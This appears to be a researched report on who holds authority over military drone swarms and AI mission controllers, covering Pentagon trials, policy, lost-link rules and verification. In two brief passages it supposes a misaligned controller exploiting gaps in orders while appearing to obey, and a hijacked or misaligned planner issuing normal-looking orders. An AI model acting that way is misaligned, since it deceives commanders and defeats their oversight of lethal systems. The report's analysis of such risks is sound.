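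Most of what is known about the entrants comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. In February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) linked OpenAI to two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. Two of the sources said OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, choose targets or connect to weapons. The Decoder names Applied Intuition as one of OpenAI's partners.

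Elon Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI also entered, according to another Bloomberg report, which Reuters could not verify. They were reportedly working on the whole project, not just translation. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that they would prefer to use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or speech) only for translation, and that it should not control how the drones behave.

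Google got through the selection but told the government on 11 February that it would take no further part, as Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported in April. Records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, which suggests but doesn't prove that the review influenced it. Anthropic, another AI company, submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon about limits on military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). It wanted guarantees, including one that its AI would not control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight.

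A six-month contest began in January and should have ended in the summer, but the department's 19 November announcement, carried by Newsroom America, named no companies and gave no results. ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could handle different kinds of vehicle. Neither criterion measures how often the software misinterprets an order.

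The department has published no results since then. The announcement quoted the chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon drone programme. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the project's leaders had set deadlines for creating a new autonomous warfare command. The Pentagon is building an organization for these fleets before the public can see how well software can direct them.

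### Fury and the evidence for it

In February, the Californian start-up Scout AI (2026) released a video of its Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator directing a ground vehicle and several drones. The product has almost the same name as the Pentagon's challenge, but Scout AI didn't say in its announcement whether it had entered.

Scout AI's account of the demonstration closely matches the central planning loop. A commander states an objective in plain language, and Fury writes a plan and submits it for approval. It then gives each machine its task and combines their video and position data into one picture. When one drone finds the target vehicle, Fury redirects the others, and the mission ends with an assessment of the damage. The company says Fury reads each vehicle's technical documentation and writes instructions in the format the vehicle already uses, so the flight software doesn't have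 to change.

All of these claims come from Scout AI. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes the system at length but cites no other source. The video is evidence that Fury can complete a mission with a small mixed group, but it gives no success rate and doesn't test whether the same software can direct a much larger fleet or keep working with poor communications. Nobody has published an independent test of Fury.

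The closest measurement by an outside group used a single drone in an office. Anthropic describes Drone-Bench, a benchmark that the AI testing company Andon Labs built and ran. Andon Labs asked 15 AI models to write software that would let a quadcopter find and follow a particular person. It divided the job into five parts and compared each model's work with programs its staff had written with AI help. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched or beat those programs on four of the five parts in its best runs, but on only three when its results were averaged over ten runs. In a test with a real drone, it followed the person more closely than the staff's program did, but it also flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

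Anthropic has an interest in how its own model appears, but it had no access to the benchmark and it reports the crash. The test was harder than Fury's job in one way, since Fury can leave the details of flying to each vehicle. But the part Fable 5 failed was turning video into a map, where it reached about 47% of the standard set by the staff's program, and a mission controller depends on a similar step to build its picture of the area. The difference between best and average runs is also a reason to be cautious about any company's video, because the company chooses which run to release.

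### Where translation ends and planning begins

OpenAI's reported limit relies on a distinction between translating an order and deciding how to carry it out. That distinction holds if only one set of instructions would satisfy the order, but if several would and the software picks one, it is planning how to carry out the order.

The software does little more than translate an order such as "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", one of DIU's samples. The operator has chosen the craft and a standard formation, in which each craft sits behind and to the left of the one in front, so the software only has to choose details such as the spacing. Another sample order is for the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The operator has set the line, but the software has to judge what counts as a threat, and it might treat a civilian truck as one or miss a real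 threat.

New Atlas gives "find the red vehicle" as an order that Fury could carry out. The order doesn't specify how many of the 24 drones over the rectangle should follow the vehicle once one of them finds it, or whether the rest should keep searching. If there are two red vehicles, the software could ask the operator which one to follow, send a drone after each, or choose the one that seems more likely to be the intended target. Asking is safest, but a controller that asks about every gap in an order loses much of the speed the Pentagon wants from it, and it can't ask when the radio link is down. A misaligned controller could also use these gaps to pursue its own goals while appearing to follow the order.

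Handing the translated order to a separate planner only moves these choices from one program to another. An approval step helps more, because the operator can see which vehicle the software has chosen before any drone moves. But Fury also changes tasks during the mission, and Scout AI doesn't say which changes the commander must approve.

A Pentagon experiment shows how hard it can be to tell who chose a target. On 8 January, in a test called Swarm Forge, one leader drone directed three others, which struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts could be true if the operator marked the tanks on a screen and the leader drone then had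 to find them from the air. In that case, if the leader drone had matched the wrong object, it could have sent the other three towards something nobody had chosen.

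## Who decides what in each design, and who decides when the link is lost?

In the Swarm Forge test, who "chose" the tanks depends on whether choosing means marking them on a screen or recognizing them from the air. Authority over a group of drones is easier to trace one decision at a time.

The search with 24 drones involves eight decisions. Somebody has to set the goal (find a vehicle and follow it) and define which vehicles are permitted targets. A person or a program has to divide up the tasks, settle the timing, permit the use of force and end the mission. The other two decisions, which drones belong to the group and who may change their software, are easy to overlook because people usually make them before take-off. But anyone who can add a drone to the group can use it to send the others false sightings, and anyone who can change the software can change all the other decisions.

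### Eight decisions in four designs

The table shows who would normally make each decision, and when. A "voting swarm" is a group that decides by consensus, and "engineers" are the people who write the rules or set the weights.

| Decision | Emergent swarm | Voting swarm | Hierarchy | Mission controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Operator, before launch, within what the engineers' rules can do | Operator, before launch or by broadcast in flight | Operator, through the top controller, at any time | Operator, at any time; the controller fills gaps in the order |
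| Permitted targets | Engineers and operator, before launch, in a description that every drone carries | Same, but the drones may vote in flight on whether a sighting matches | Operator sets limits; leaders match sightings in flight | Operator sets limits; the controller matches sightings in flight |
| Division of tasks | Each drone picks its own in flight, under the engineers' rules | The drones, by vote or auction in flight, under the engineers' formula | Top controller between squads and leaders within them, in flight | Controller, in flight |
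| Timing | Each drone, when its sensors trigger a rule | The drones, once enough of them agree | Top controller, with details left to leaders | Controller, in flight |
| Use of force | Operator while the link works; otherwise a rule from before launch | Operator, unless the engineers let a vote suffice | Operator, or a leader with delegated permission | Operator, or the controller with delegated permission |
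| Stopping | Operator by broadcast; each drone at preset limits of time, area or battery | Operator by broadcast; a vote; preset limits | Operator, through the leaders; preset limits | Operator or controller; preset limits |
| Membership | Whoever issues the radio keys, before launch | Key issuer, before launch, who also fixes the number of voters | Key issuer, before launch; the top controller forms squads | Key issuer, before launch; the controller can drop a drone in flight |
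| Software | Manufacturer and anyone else able to approve updates, usually between missions | Same | Same | Same |

Engineers can reassign any of these decisions. For example, they could give a mission controller no control over the use of force, or let an emergent swarm take a new goal by radio. But as normally arranged, the four designs differ mainly in the middle rows. In all four, the operator sets the goal and whoever controls the updates can change the software. As control becomes less central, decisions about timing and the division of tasks move from one program to many.

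### Authority that people use before launch

People exercise most of the authority over an emergent swarm before the drones take off, so the swarm's column can seem to show little authority.

Programmers define what counts as a target before the operator gives an order. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of an order to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around any that the swarm finds. This order works only if programmers have already defined "red thing" and "protective boundary". The vehicle in the search must also be defined in advance. Suppose 40 other vehicles cross the rectangle while the drones are looking. If the engineers make the camera program strict enough to wrongly accept only 1% of them, the drones will follow a wrong vehicle in fewer than half of all searches. If the program wrongly accepts 10%, the drones will follow four wrong vehicles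 in an average search. The operator gives the same order in both cases and may never have seen the setting.

Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, describes "playbooks" that the US Naval Postgraduate School was developing, which let an operator pick a predefined behaviour for the whole swarm. She expected this to become the most common way to control swarms in battle, but warned that a playbook reflects its designers' intentions rather than the operator's.

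She draws a comparison with two American air-defence systems. Commanders using the Aegis naval system write a doctrine for each mission that limits what the system may do. Operators of the Patriot missile system choose from several preset modes on a display, so more of the intent behind a launch comes from the system's designers and testers. An emergent swarm is closer to Aegis if the operator can set the boundary, the target description and the conditions for using force before each flight, and closer to Patriot if the operator can only choose "search" or "patrol".

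In principle, operators could also adjust the weights. According to Verbruggen, engineers mostly set them during development because the effect of a change on the whole group is hard to predict. An operator who can change a weight may therefore have no sound basis for choosing a new value.

### Does anybody decide what emerges?

The opposing view is that nobody decides what an emergent swarm does. Engineers write rules for one drone, and the group's behaviour comes from thousands of interactions they did not write. There is good evidence for this. The Hungarian quadcopters, for instance, formed flight patterns that nobody had programmed. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how individual rules lead to group behaviour, and the experts they consulted thought that behaviour might be predictable only in limited circumstances. Verbruggen goes further and calls the swarm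 an abstraction, because only the individual drones physically exist. An operator can therefore change what the drones do and wait for the effect, but cannot command the swarm itself.

However, engineers can choose a group's behaviour even if they can't predict it from the group's rules. They can run the group, watch what it does and change the settings until they like the result. Verbruggen describes swarm engineering as a long series of such experiments, and the Hungarian team automated the process.

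One test of whether a position carries authority is whether a different person in it could have deliberately changed what the group did. The people who set the weights easily pass this test, since changing a single weight at Bordeaux was enough to line up the whole flock.

This answer covers only conditions similar to those the engineers tried. If a jammer or another swarm pushes the drones into an untested situation, the result may be one that nobody chose. Nobody chooses the small outcomes either, such as which of the 24 drones finds the vehicle. But someone decided to launch the drones, and someone decided how much testing was enough, though the person most likely to be blamed may be neither of them. Verbruggen thinks people must remain fully accountable for the outcome of a mission, but asks whether it is fair to put that burden on an operator who is struggling to control the weapon.

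### What the operator can still change in flight

Verbruggen lists four ways to influence a swarm once it is flying. The operator can switch it to another set of rules, change a setting, steer one drone so that the others respond to it, or alter what the drones perceive around them. For example, the operator can place digital marks that keep drones out of an area, or simulate predators that the drones flee from.

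In the search, an operator who wanted more drones in the north could place a simulated attractor there. Drones would drift towards it, but the operator couldn't choose which ones went or exactly how many. With a mission controller, the operator could send exactly six.

Timing commands is also difficult, because a swarm takes a while to settle after one and a second can make matters worse. In Verbruggen's example, a swarm that has partly broken up may break up further if the operator keeps telling it to regroup, so doing nothing can be better. Researchers call this "neglect benevolence". It requires the operator to know the swarm's state, which people struggled to judge in studies Verbruggen cites.

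Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reported in 2020 that nobody had validated a way for people to direct swarms that would still work as the swarms grew. But they argue that people don't necessarily lose control when drones make decisions among themselves. In their example, a person still decides on the use of force by picking the target and authorizing the swarm to attack. The drones then divide the tasks according to which of them is close enough and carries the right payload.

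### Five systems against the table

The Pentagon's research agency DARPA took a similar approach in its CODE programme, which dealt with groups of uncrewed aircraft operating where communications are poor. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the vehicles share a plan and recommend actions, and a human supervisor approves them, rejects them or tells the group to collect more data. So the vehicles propose which of them does each task and when, and the supervisor can veto both. CODE's project manager didn't regard it as a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare it to a wolf pack or a basketball team, in which each member is sophisticated and knows the plan.

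Companies and governments have reasons to make newer systems sound both highly autonomous and fully under human control, so their descriptions are claims rather than findings. Auterion, whose software coordinated the Swarm Forge drones, sells a product called Nemyx, which it says can join drones from different manufacturers into one swarm if they all run Auterion's software. If Nemyx works as Auterion says the Swarm Forge test did, the operator still chooses the targets. In that case the bottom row of the table matters most, because whoever can approve an Auterion update has authority over every drone in the swarm, regardless of manufacturer.

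The Ukrainian company Swarmer says that troops have used its software in combat, typically with a few drones at a time, such as one for reconnaissance and two that drop bombs. By its account, people choose the target and authorize the strike, and the drones settle which of them attacks first. Swarmer therefore counts as a voting design for timing and the division of tasks, but not for the use of force. An operator can still follow what each of three drones is doing, so this experience is weak evidence about groups of a hundred.

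Sine Engineering, also from Ukraine, presents Pasika ("apiary") as a way for one pilot to run many drones. The company says that software handles routine flight and the pilot can take over individual drones. By that description, the drones don't need to decide anything together, and Pasika is closer to a mission controller with a pilot attached than to an emergent swarm. The pilot decides on the use of force as long as they fly each attack by hand, but they can fly only one drone that way at a time. A customer who wanted several simultaneous strikes would have to leave decisions about force to software.

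Chinese state media have shown Atlas, a system in which one vehicle launches fixed-wing drones and another commands them. A command vehicle suggests central or hierarchical control, at least over the goal and the launch. The drones may still divide targets among themselves in flight, and film of a successful strike doesn't show whether a person, the vehicle's software or the drones picked the target.

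### What US policy asks of commanders and engineers

The main American rule on these decisions is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve every shot. According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

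The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The same 24 drones could fall under either heading without any change in how they flock or vote. They are semi-autonomous if the operator picks the vehicle and they decide only which of them strikes it. They are autonomous if they may also decide which vehicle to strike.

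The directive also requires a weapon to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its link cannot get that input, so in that case it must end the attack.

The directive may change soon. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit people's ability to exercise judgement over force. In early September, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* pointed out that the administration had also told the Pentagon to preserve the chain of command. News coverage since the deadline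 hasn't reported a new version, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

A definition based on a weapon that selects targets is hard to apply when several programs share the selection. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The argument is particularly strong for a mission controller. If software on a ground station picks the target vehicle and a drone only flies to it, inspectors who examined only the drone would find no program that selects targets.

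The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes a possible future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice. But an operator who only monitors would have less authority than one who initiates, because an attack would go ahead unless the operator noticed a mistake in time.

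MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September, a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. The guidance covers the department's software in general, but in a swarm the reviewer could have more influence than the operator over what happens, because one approved change can reach every drone.

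### When the link goes silent

A drone's *lost-link rule* is what it is programmed to do when it stops receiving signals from its controller or operator. It might fly home, land, circle until the link returns, or carry on with its last task. Engineers and operators have to choose this rule before launch, so when the link breaks, the decision passes from the person watching the drone to the people who chose the rule earlier, with less information.

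The right lost-link rule depends on the task. If drone 11 is following the vehicle when its link fails, going home would lose the vehicle, but carrying on could take the drone over the village. An operator might set a rule that lets the drone follow for five minutes within the search area, then makes it return, and forbids it to strike at any point.

If the controller is on one of the drones and fails, another drone can take over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe rules of succession under which the drone with the lowest tail number, or the one flying highest, becomes the new controller. This works only if the successor has the necessary software and computing power. The rule yields a single successor only while all the remaining drones can reach one another.

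Suppose the search group of 24 drones splits into parts of 14 and 10 that can't contact each other. Each part promotes its lowest-numbered drone to controller, and both controllers may send a drone after the same vehicle. Engineers can prevent this by giving full authority only to a part with more than half of the original group. That requires at least 13 drones, and two separate parts can't both have 13. But if the group splits into three parts of eight, none of them may act. That may be acceptable for the use of force but bad for avoiding collisions, so engineers could apply the majority rule to force and leave collision avoidance to each drone.

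### Swarms that elect a leader

Some researchers want groups to change their design as a normal part of flight, not just after a failure. In Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues' *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), robots start as equals, then link themselves into a branching hierarchy and accept one robot as its temporary "brain". Sensor information travels up the branches and instructions travel down. The brain can supervise sensing, movement and decisions for all the robots below it.

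The structure is temporary. A group can split into several, each with its own brain, and small groups can merge into a larger one with a single brain. If a brain fails, another robot replaces it. The researchers ran missions with real flying and ground robots, including a search-and-rescue task, and simulated groups of up to 250 robots. They took the idea from earlier work on robots that physically attach to each other and act as one body.

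Earlier swarms had leaders too, but Zhu and colleagues note that engineers usually chose them in advance. In a flock, some drones may have more influence than others, but this ranking emerges from interactions between pairs of neighbours and nobody explicitly controls it. A self-organizing nervous system has a temporary, identifiable leader.

Such a group moves from the table's emergent column to its hierarchy column and back during a single mission. The robots determine which of them leads, but the engineers who wrote their rules decided what qualifies a robot to lead and how far its powers extend. If the rules favour the robot with the most links to others, that robot would gain authority over the use of force as well as movement, unless the engineers had separated the two.

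### Planners that let go

In *Facultative Swarming*, Zhou and Hunt (2026) describe a system that begins with a central planner, which gives up control of some or all of the robots when central control takes too many resources or becomes too dangerous. Biologists call a behaviour facultative if an animal can adopt it when conditions favour it and drop it later, as a cuttlefish does with camouflage. Zhou and Hunt likewise treat swarming as a mode that a group of robots can enter and leave.

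A central planner may hand control to the drones for three kinds of reasons. The first is a shortage of computing power, bandwidth, battery, time or something else the planner needs. The second is a threat, such as an enemy who can locate the drones by their radio signals or who may have broken into the planner. The third is a break in the structure, as when some robots lose contact after entering a building or the human operator becomes unavailable. The planner can give up control of one region and keep the rest. If six of the 24 search drones flew behind a hill, they could coordinate locally while the other 18 stayed under central control.

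For each region, the system compares two costs:

J_C = E_C + (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …)

J_D = E_D + γΦ

J_C, the cost of central control, is E_C, the ordinary cost of carrying out the planner's instructions, plus a penalty for each source of stress S, such as lost messages or a risk of detection. The weights w set how much each source counts. J_D is the cost of decentralized control. E_D reflects the poorer plans that local rules produce, and γΦ is the expected cost of reconciling the robots' separate pictures of the world afterwards. The weight γ sets how much that work, Φ, counts.

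If the system simply chose the lower cost, a small fluctuation could make it switch back and forth. Zhou and Hunt therefore require a clear margin in each direction:

- switch from central to decentralized control if J_C > J_D + h₁
- return to central control if J_D > J_C + h₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are the margins. A thermostat works similarly when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

In an invented example, E_C is 10, J_D is 16 and both margins are 3. Lost messages are the only source of stress, and each percentage point of loss adds 0.3 to J_C. Central control ends when J_C exceeds 19, at more than 30% loss, and returns when J_C falls below 13, at less than 10% loss. Between 10% and 30%, the group stays in whichever mode it is already in. If an engineer doubled the weight on lost messages to 0.6, central control would end at 15% loss instead. This would change who directs the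 drones over a wide range of conditions, even though the planner and the local rules stayed the same.

Zhou and Hunt concede that nobody has a good way to choose these weights. The rule requires one number for each factor, but an overloaded computer, a risk of detection and a legal ban on certain radio frequencies have no common unit.

### What the 80% and 50% thresholds tested

To test the switching, Zhou and Hunt simulated only one reason for giving up central control, an overloaded planner. Their robots had to carry objects, some of which needed several robots, along paths that didn't collide. The system had three modes. In the first, a central planner found the best possible teams and routes. In the second, a faster central planner found good teams and routes, but not necessarily the best. In the third, the robots were to stop using the planner and follow local rules.

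One experiment varied the workload over time. The system moved down a mode when planning took too long for several batches of tasks in a row, and moved back up after several successful batches. It never switched rapidly back and forth between modes. It moved down and stayed there when the load rose permanently, and moved down and back up as the load rose and fell in pulses.

The other experiment increased the number of robots and measured the share of batches each planner finished within its time limit. The system switched from the best planner to the faster one when this share fell below 80%, and gave up central control when the faster planner's share fell below 50%. Zhou and Hunt set the second threshold lower because giving up central control is more disruptive than switching planners. For each number of robots, the system used the mode with the lowest travel cost that could still keep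 up.

The results show that the switching logic is stable when computing power is the only problem, but they do not yet amount to evidence about drones. No robots moved, even in simulation. The researchers drew planning times and costs at random from distributions based on earlier benchmark runs, and published representative examples. For the decentralized mode, those distributions came from a simple planning program, not from robots following local rules. The simulation also didn't include jamming, lost contact or a suspect planner.

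It also did not reproduce the switch, during which real drones would keep moving. If 15 of the 24 drones had changed mode and nine had not, neither the planner's guarantees nor the local rules would cover the whole group. Zhou and Hunt call this a "window of vulnerability" and leave open how long it could last. The window could matter if a stop order arrives partway through the switch.

### Who may call the drones back?

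The switching rule doesn't specify who does the calculation. Zhou and Hunt conclude that the central planner always gives the order to release control, because it is present and still has the overall picture at that point. The decision to return to central control can be made in different places, depending on why the planner released it.

If the drones disconnected because the planner was overloaded, the planner can decide when they reconnect. It can keep a low-bandwidth monitoring channel open, work out when it has capacity again, and tell the drones to rejoin. In three other cases, the drones have to decide. If they have flown out of range, the planner cannot reach them. If they have gone silent to avoid detection, a message from the planner could expose them. If they suspect that someone has broken into the planner, they have no reason to trust its message. Each drone watches one signal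 it can measure itself, such as whether it has a connection or still detects a threat, and the drones agree among themselves before they rejoin.

In the meantime, the drones have two sets of instructions. One is the planner's last update, which fits the situation well at first but goes out of date as the drones move. The other is a baseline that engineers stored in each drone before the mission, which is less specific but doesn't expire. Zhou and Hunt suggest that the drones rely on the update first and gradually shift to the baseline. The longer the silence lasts, the more authority passes from the planner back to the engineers. They also leave open how to manage this handover.

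The planner orders the shedding when it can detect a problem in advance. If a link fails without warning, the planner cannot order it, and the drones have to detect the loss of contact and change mode themselves. The claim that the planner always orders the shedding is therefore too strong.

The claim fits even less well with the paper's rule that drones reject the planner's authority and fall back on consensus when they detect abnormal orders. They would have to do this without waiting for the planner to release them, since a hijacked planner could calculate that central control was working perfectly and never hand over control. The claim and the rule are compatible only if the drones have a separate power to leave central control, which the switching formula does not give them.

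To abandon a planner that gives abnormal orders, the drones need a test for such orders, which Zhou and Hunt neither specify nor simulate. A test that flags orders too readily would let the drones desert a sound planner over an unusual but legitimate order, such as a sudden recall, while one that flags too few would miss a hijacked or misaligned planner whose orders stayed within the normal range. The drones would also need a way to establish that the planner was trustworthy again before they returned to it, which Zhou and Hunt describe as a difficult problem in itself.

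## Which design is easier to audit?

Drones can recognize an abnormal order only if somebody has worked out what normal orders look like, which is part of an audit. Auditors need to predict before launch what the group will do, see what it is doing in flight, and explain afterwards why it acted as it did. Neither design is better for all three tasks. An engineer can read a swarm's local rules in an afternoon, but it is hard to work out what the drones will do together. A central plan lists where every drone will go, but if a learned program wrote it, nobody may be able to tell why the program chose that plan.

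### Searching every state before launch

Model checking can find failures under conditions that nobody thought to try in a test flight. It is the most widely used way to verify robots, according to *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018). Engineers write a simplified model in which the system is always in one of a finite number of states, and a property that should hold, such as "no two drones ever occupy the same square". A program then takes every permitted starting state and works out which states could follow, repeating this for each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a violation, it prints the steps that led there. If it finds none, the property holds in every possible run of the model.

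Checking every state a swarm can be in is difficult because there are so many. Suppose each search drone can be in only ten states, such as climbing, searching or returning. Two drones then have 100 joint states, and 24 drones have 10²⁴. A computer that examined a billion of these per second would need about 32 million years to check them all. Engineers call this rapid growth state explosion. A group with a mission controller has even more states, because the drones' joint states are multiplied by the controller's own.

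If the drones are identical and a property depends only on how many are in each state, the program can count drones instead of tracking each one. This cuts 10²⁴ joint states to about 39 million, which a laptop can handle. But collisions depend on where each drone is, and including positions makes the number of states enormous again.

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, used model checking to test whether any robot following the alpha algorithm could lose contact for good. The algorithm is a set of local rules that other researchers had already run on real robots. A robot drives forwards while it has enough neighbours in radio range and turns round when it has too few. Once back in range, it turns left or right at random and drives on.

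In the model, the robots move on a small grid whose edges wrap round, so a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. On the smallest grid, a robot has 25 possible positions, four headings and two modes of movement, which makes 200 states. Two robots have 40,000 joint states, three have 8 million, and 24 would have more than 10⁵⁵.

The property held for two robots moving in step but failed for three. In one failing run, two robots drove north and the third drove south. The third lost contact, turned round and followed the others at the same speed, so it never caught up. The other two were still in contact with each other, so their rules did not make them wait. Researchers already knew of this weakness, and a later algorithm called beta corrects it. The model checker found the weakness automatically, and a separate simulation reproduced it.

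The result depended on how the model handled time. When the robots took turns to move, even two of them could lose each other permanently. Dixon and colleagues judged those versions unrealistic because the real robots move at nearly the same speed and check for contact several times per step. The wording of the property also matters, because a group of four or more could satisfy it even after splitting in two for good, as long as every robot kept one neighbour. The 24 search drones could pass this check while flying apart in two groups of 12.

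### Proofs for groups of any size

A result for three robots doesn't automatically apply to 24. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (2015) gives a way to check groups of any size. Their program models one or a few robots exactly and merges all the others into a single stand-in. The stand-in records which states those robots are in, but not how many are in each.

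A property that holds in this merged model holds for any number of robots. If the property fails, the result is inconclusive, because the model allows behavior that no real group can produce. The program then looks for a cutoff, a group size beyond which adding robots cannot change whether the property holds.

For a version of alpha in which each robot needs two neighbours, the cutoff was three robots. A group of three could lose contact permanently, so a swarm of 24 or 1,000 could too. The main test for the cutoff took about nine minutes, and checking the group of three took another 15 seconds.

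The program could check five robots directly but ran out of time with seven. The five robots had 2.8 × 10³⁴ reachable states, but the check took just over three minutes because the program stores large sets of states in a compressed form instead of listing them. A state count like 10²⁴ therefore doesn't by itself rule out a check. Much depends on how regular the states are, and engineers may not find that out until they try.

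The method assumes identical robots in a finite area, and the test left out collision avoidance. For some swarms no cutoff exists, and the program may never finish. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, a companion paper by the same two researchers, describes a procedure that is sound and complete for the kind of swarm they define, meaning that it gives no wrong answers and misses no right ones. Their later paper, *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, extends the same approach to groups that reach consensus on an opinion.

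Proof gets harder as the model comes closer to a real drone. Horaira's simulated drones, for example, chose their positions partly at random. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, show that when a swarm's rules involve chance, no program can settle every question about a swarm of unknown size, though theirs can settle some. Continuous movement also makes proof harder. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) combines smooth motion with sudden changes of mode. In one set of tests, the software verified every case with one or two robots, but had verified no case with three after 60 seconds, though a longer run might have succeeded.

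Better encodings can reduce the number of states a model checker has to examine. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) describes robots' positions relative to one another instead of on a map. This gave the same results for the alpha algorithm with fewer states, but memory still limited how large a model the researchers could check.

### Evidence in place of proof

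In *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* (2015), Herd, Luck and colleagues argue that emergent behaviour, by definition, cannot be reduced to the properties of the individual parts. They propose approximate verification instead. Simulation can supply approximate evidence. If 300 simulated missions under randomly chosen conditions all end safely, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such missions would end unsafely. That confidence doesn't extend to conditions the simulator leaves out.

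Regulators often accept this sort of evidence as part of an assurance case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out a six-stage process for building one for a swarm, adapted from AMLAS, an existing process for systems that use machine learning. The main change is that engineers specify safety for the swarm as a whole, because drones that each follow their rules correctly can still fail as a group. For the search, a suitable requirement might be that the swarm looks at every part of the rectangle at least once every ten minutes, a requirement that no single drone could meet or break alone.

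An assurance case can't be more reliable than the models it is based on. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), which takes its requirements from AERoS, notes that few methods connect a model of the whole swarm with models of its individual robots. The methods that do have not used simulation data to keep the formal models accurate.

### Searching simulations for a crash

Random simulations are poor at finding rare failures, so engineers also use programs that search for them. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) built two such programs to find missions in which one drone's false position reading makes another drone crash. Each program first simulates a mission without interference. If the mission ends safely, the program repeats it with one drone's position reading wrong by 5 or 10 m, and keeps changing the conditions to look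 for a failure. A drone that crashes or gets stuck counts as a failure only if its own reading was correct.

The researchers tested two decentralized algorithms. One is the 2018 flocking algorithm of Vásárhelyi and colleagues, which had flown 30 real quadcopters without a collision. The other is Reza Olfati-Saber's 2002 algorithm, which steers drones with imaginary forces of attraction and repulsion. The researchers ran 100 missions for each combination of group size and error, and none had a collision without the false reading. The table shows the share of missions in which the newer program, SwarmFuzzBinary, found a failure.

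| Algorithm and error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vásárhelyi, 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vásárhelyi, 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

The averages are 60.2% for the first algorithm and 86.5% for the second. Larger groups did worse because they were more crowded. In the 2018 algorithm, the cause was the weighting of the rules. When one drone appeared to drift away, its neighbour's response to keep the formation could outweigh its avoidance of an obstacle. Anyone could have read those rules in advance without noticing that a 5 m error in one place could cause a crash in another.

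These figures measure how often a determined search finds a weakness, not the chance of a crash on an ordinary flight. The missions also had no wind and only fixed obstacles.

A clean result can mean that the testing program missed failures. The older program, SwarmFuzzGraph, found failures in an average of 48.8% of missions with the 2018 algorithm but none with Olfati-Saber's. An auditor who had only that program might have approved Olfati-Saber's algorithm, which later did worse. With five drones and an error of 10 m, random search found failures in 8% of missions using the 2018 algorithm, compared with 49% for SwarmFuzzGraph.

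Yao and colleagues left out centrally controlled groups, arguing that a single point of failure makes them less resilient, so their results don't show that a mission controller would cope better. The controller would plan for every drone using the same false position, and an error of less than 10 m is hard to tell from ordinary satellite positioning error.

### What an explicit plan adds

A mission controller that follows a fixed script is much easier to check. Software can compare every pair of routes before take-off, as with a light show. The auditor can inspect the routes without understanding how the planner works.

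Zhou and Hunt make a similar point about robots in general. They describe centrally planned systems as verifiable, and say that pure swarms give up the formal verifiability that industrial certification demands. Their claim about swarms goes a little too far, since researchers have proved some things about swarms of any size. Their claim about central planning is also less true of a controller that replans in flight. Before launch, an auditor can check the first plan but not the hundreds that may replace it, because they depend on where the vehicle goes. Predicting those plans means reasoning about the planning program itself, which brings back the state explosion.

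If the planner uses the Hungarian method, auditors at least know that every assignment it produces has the lowest possible total flying time, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for a language model that turns orders into tasks.

### Watching the group in flight

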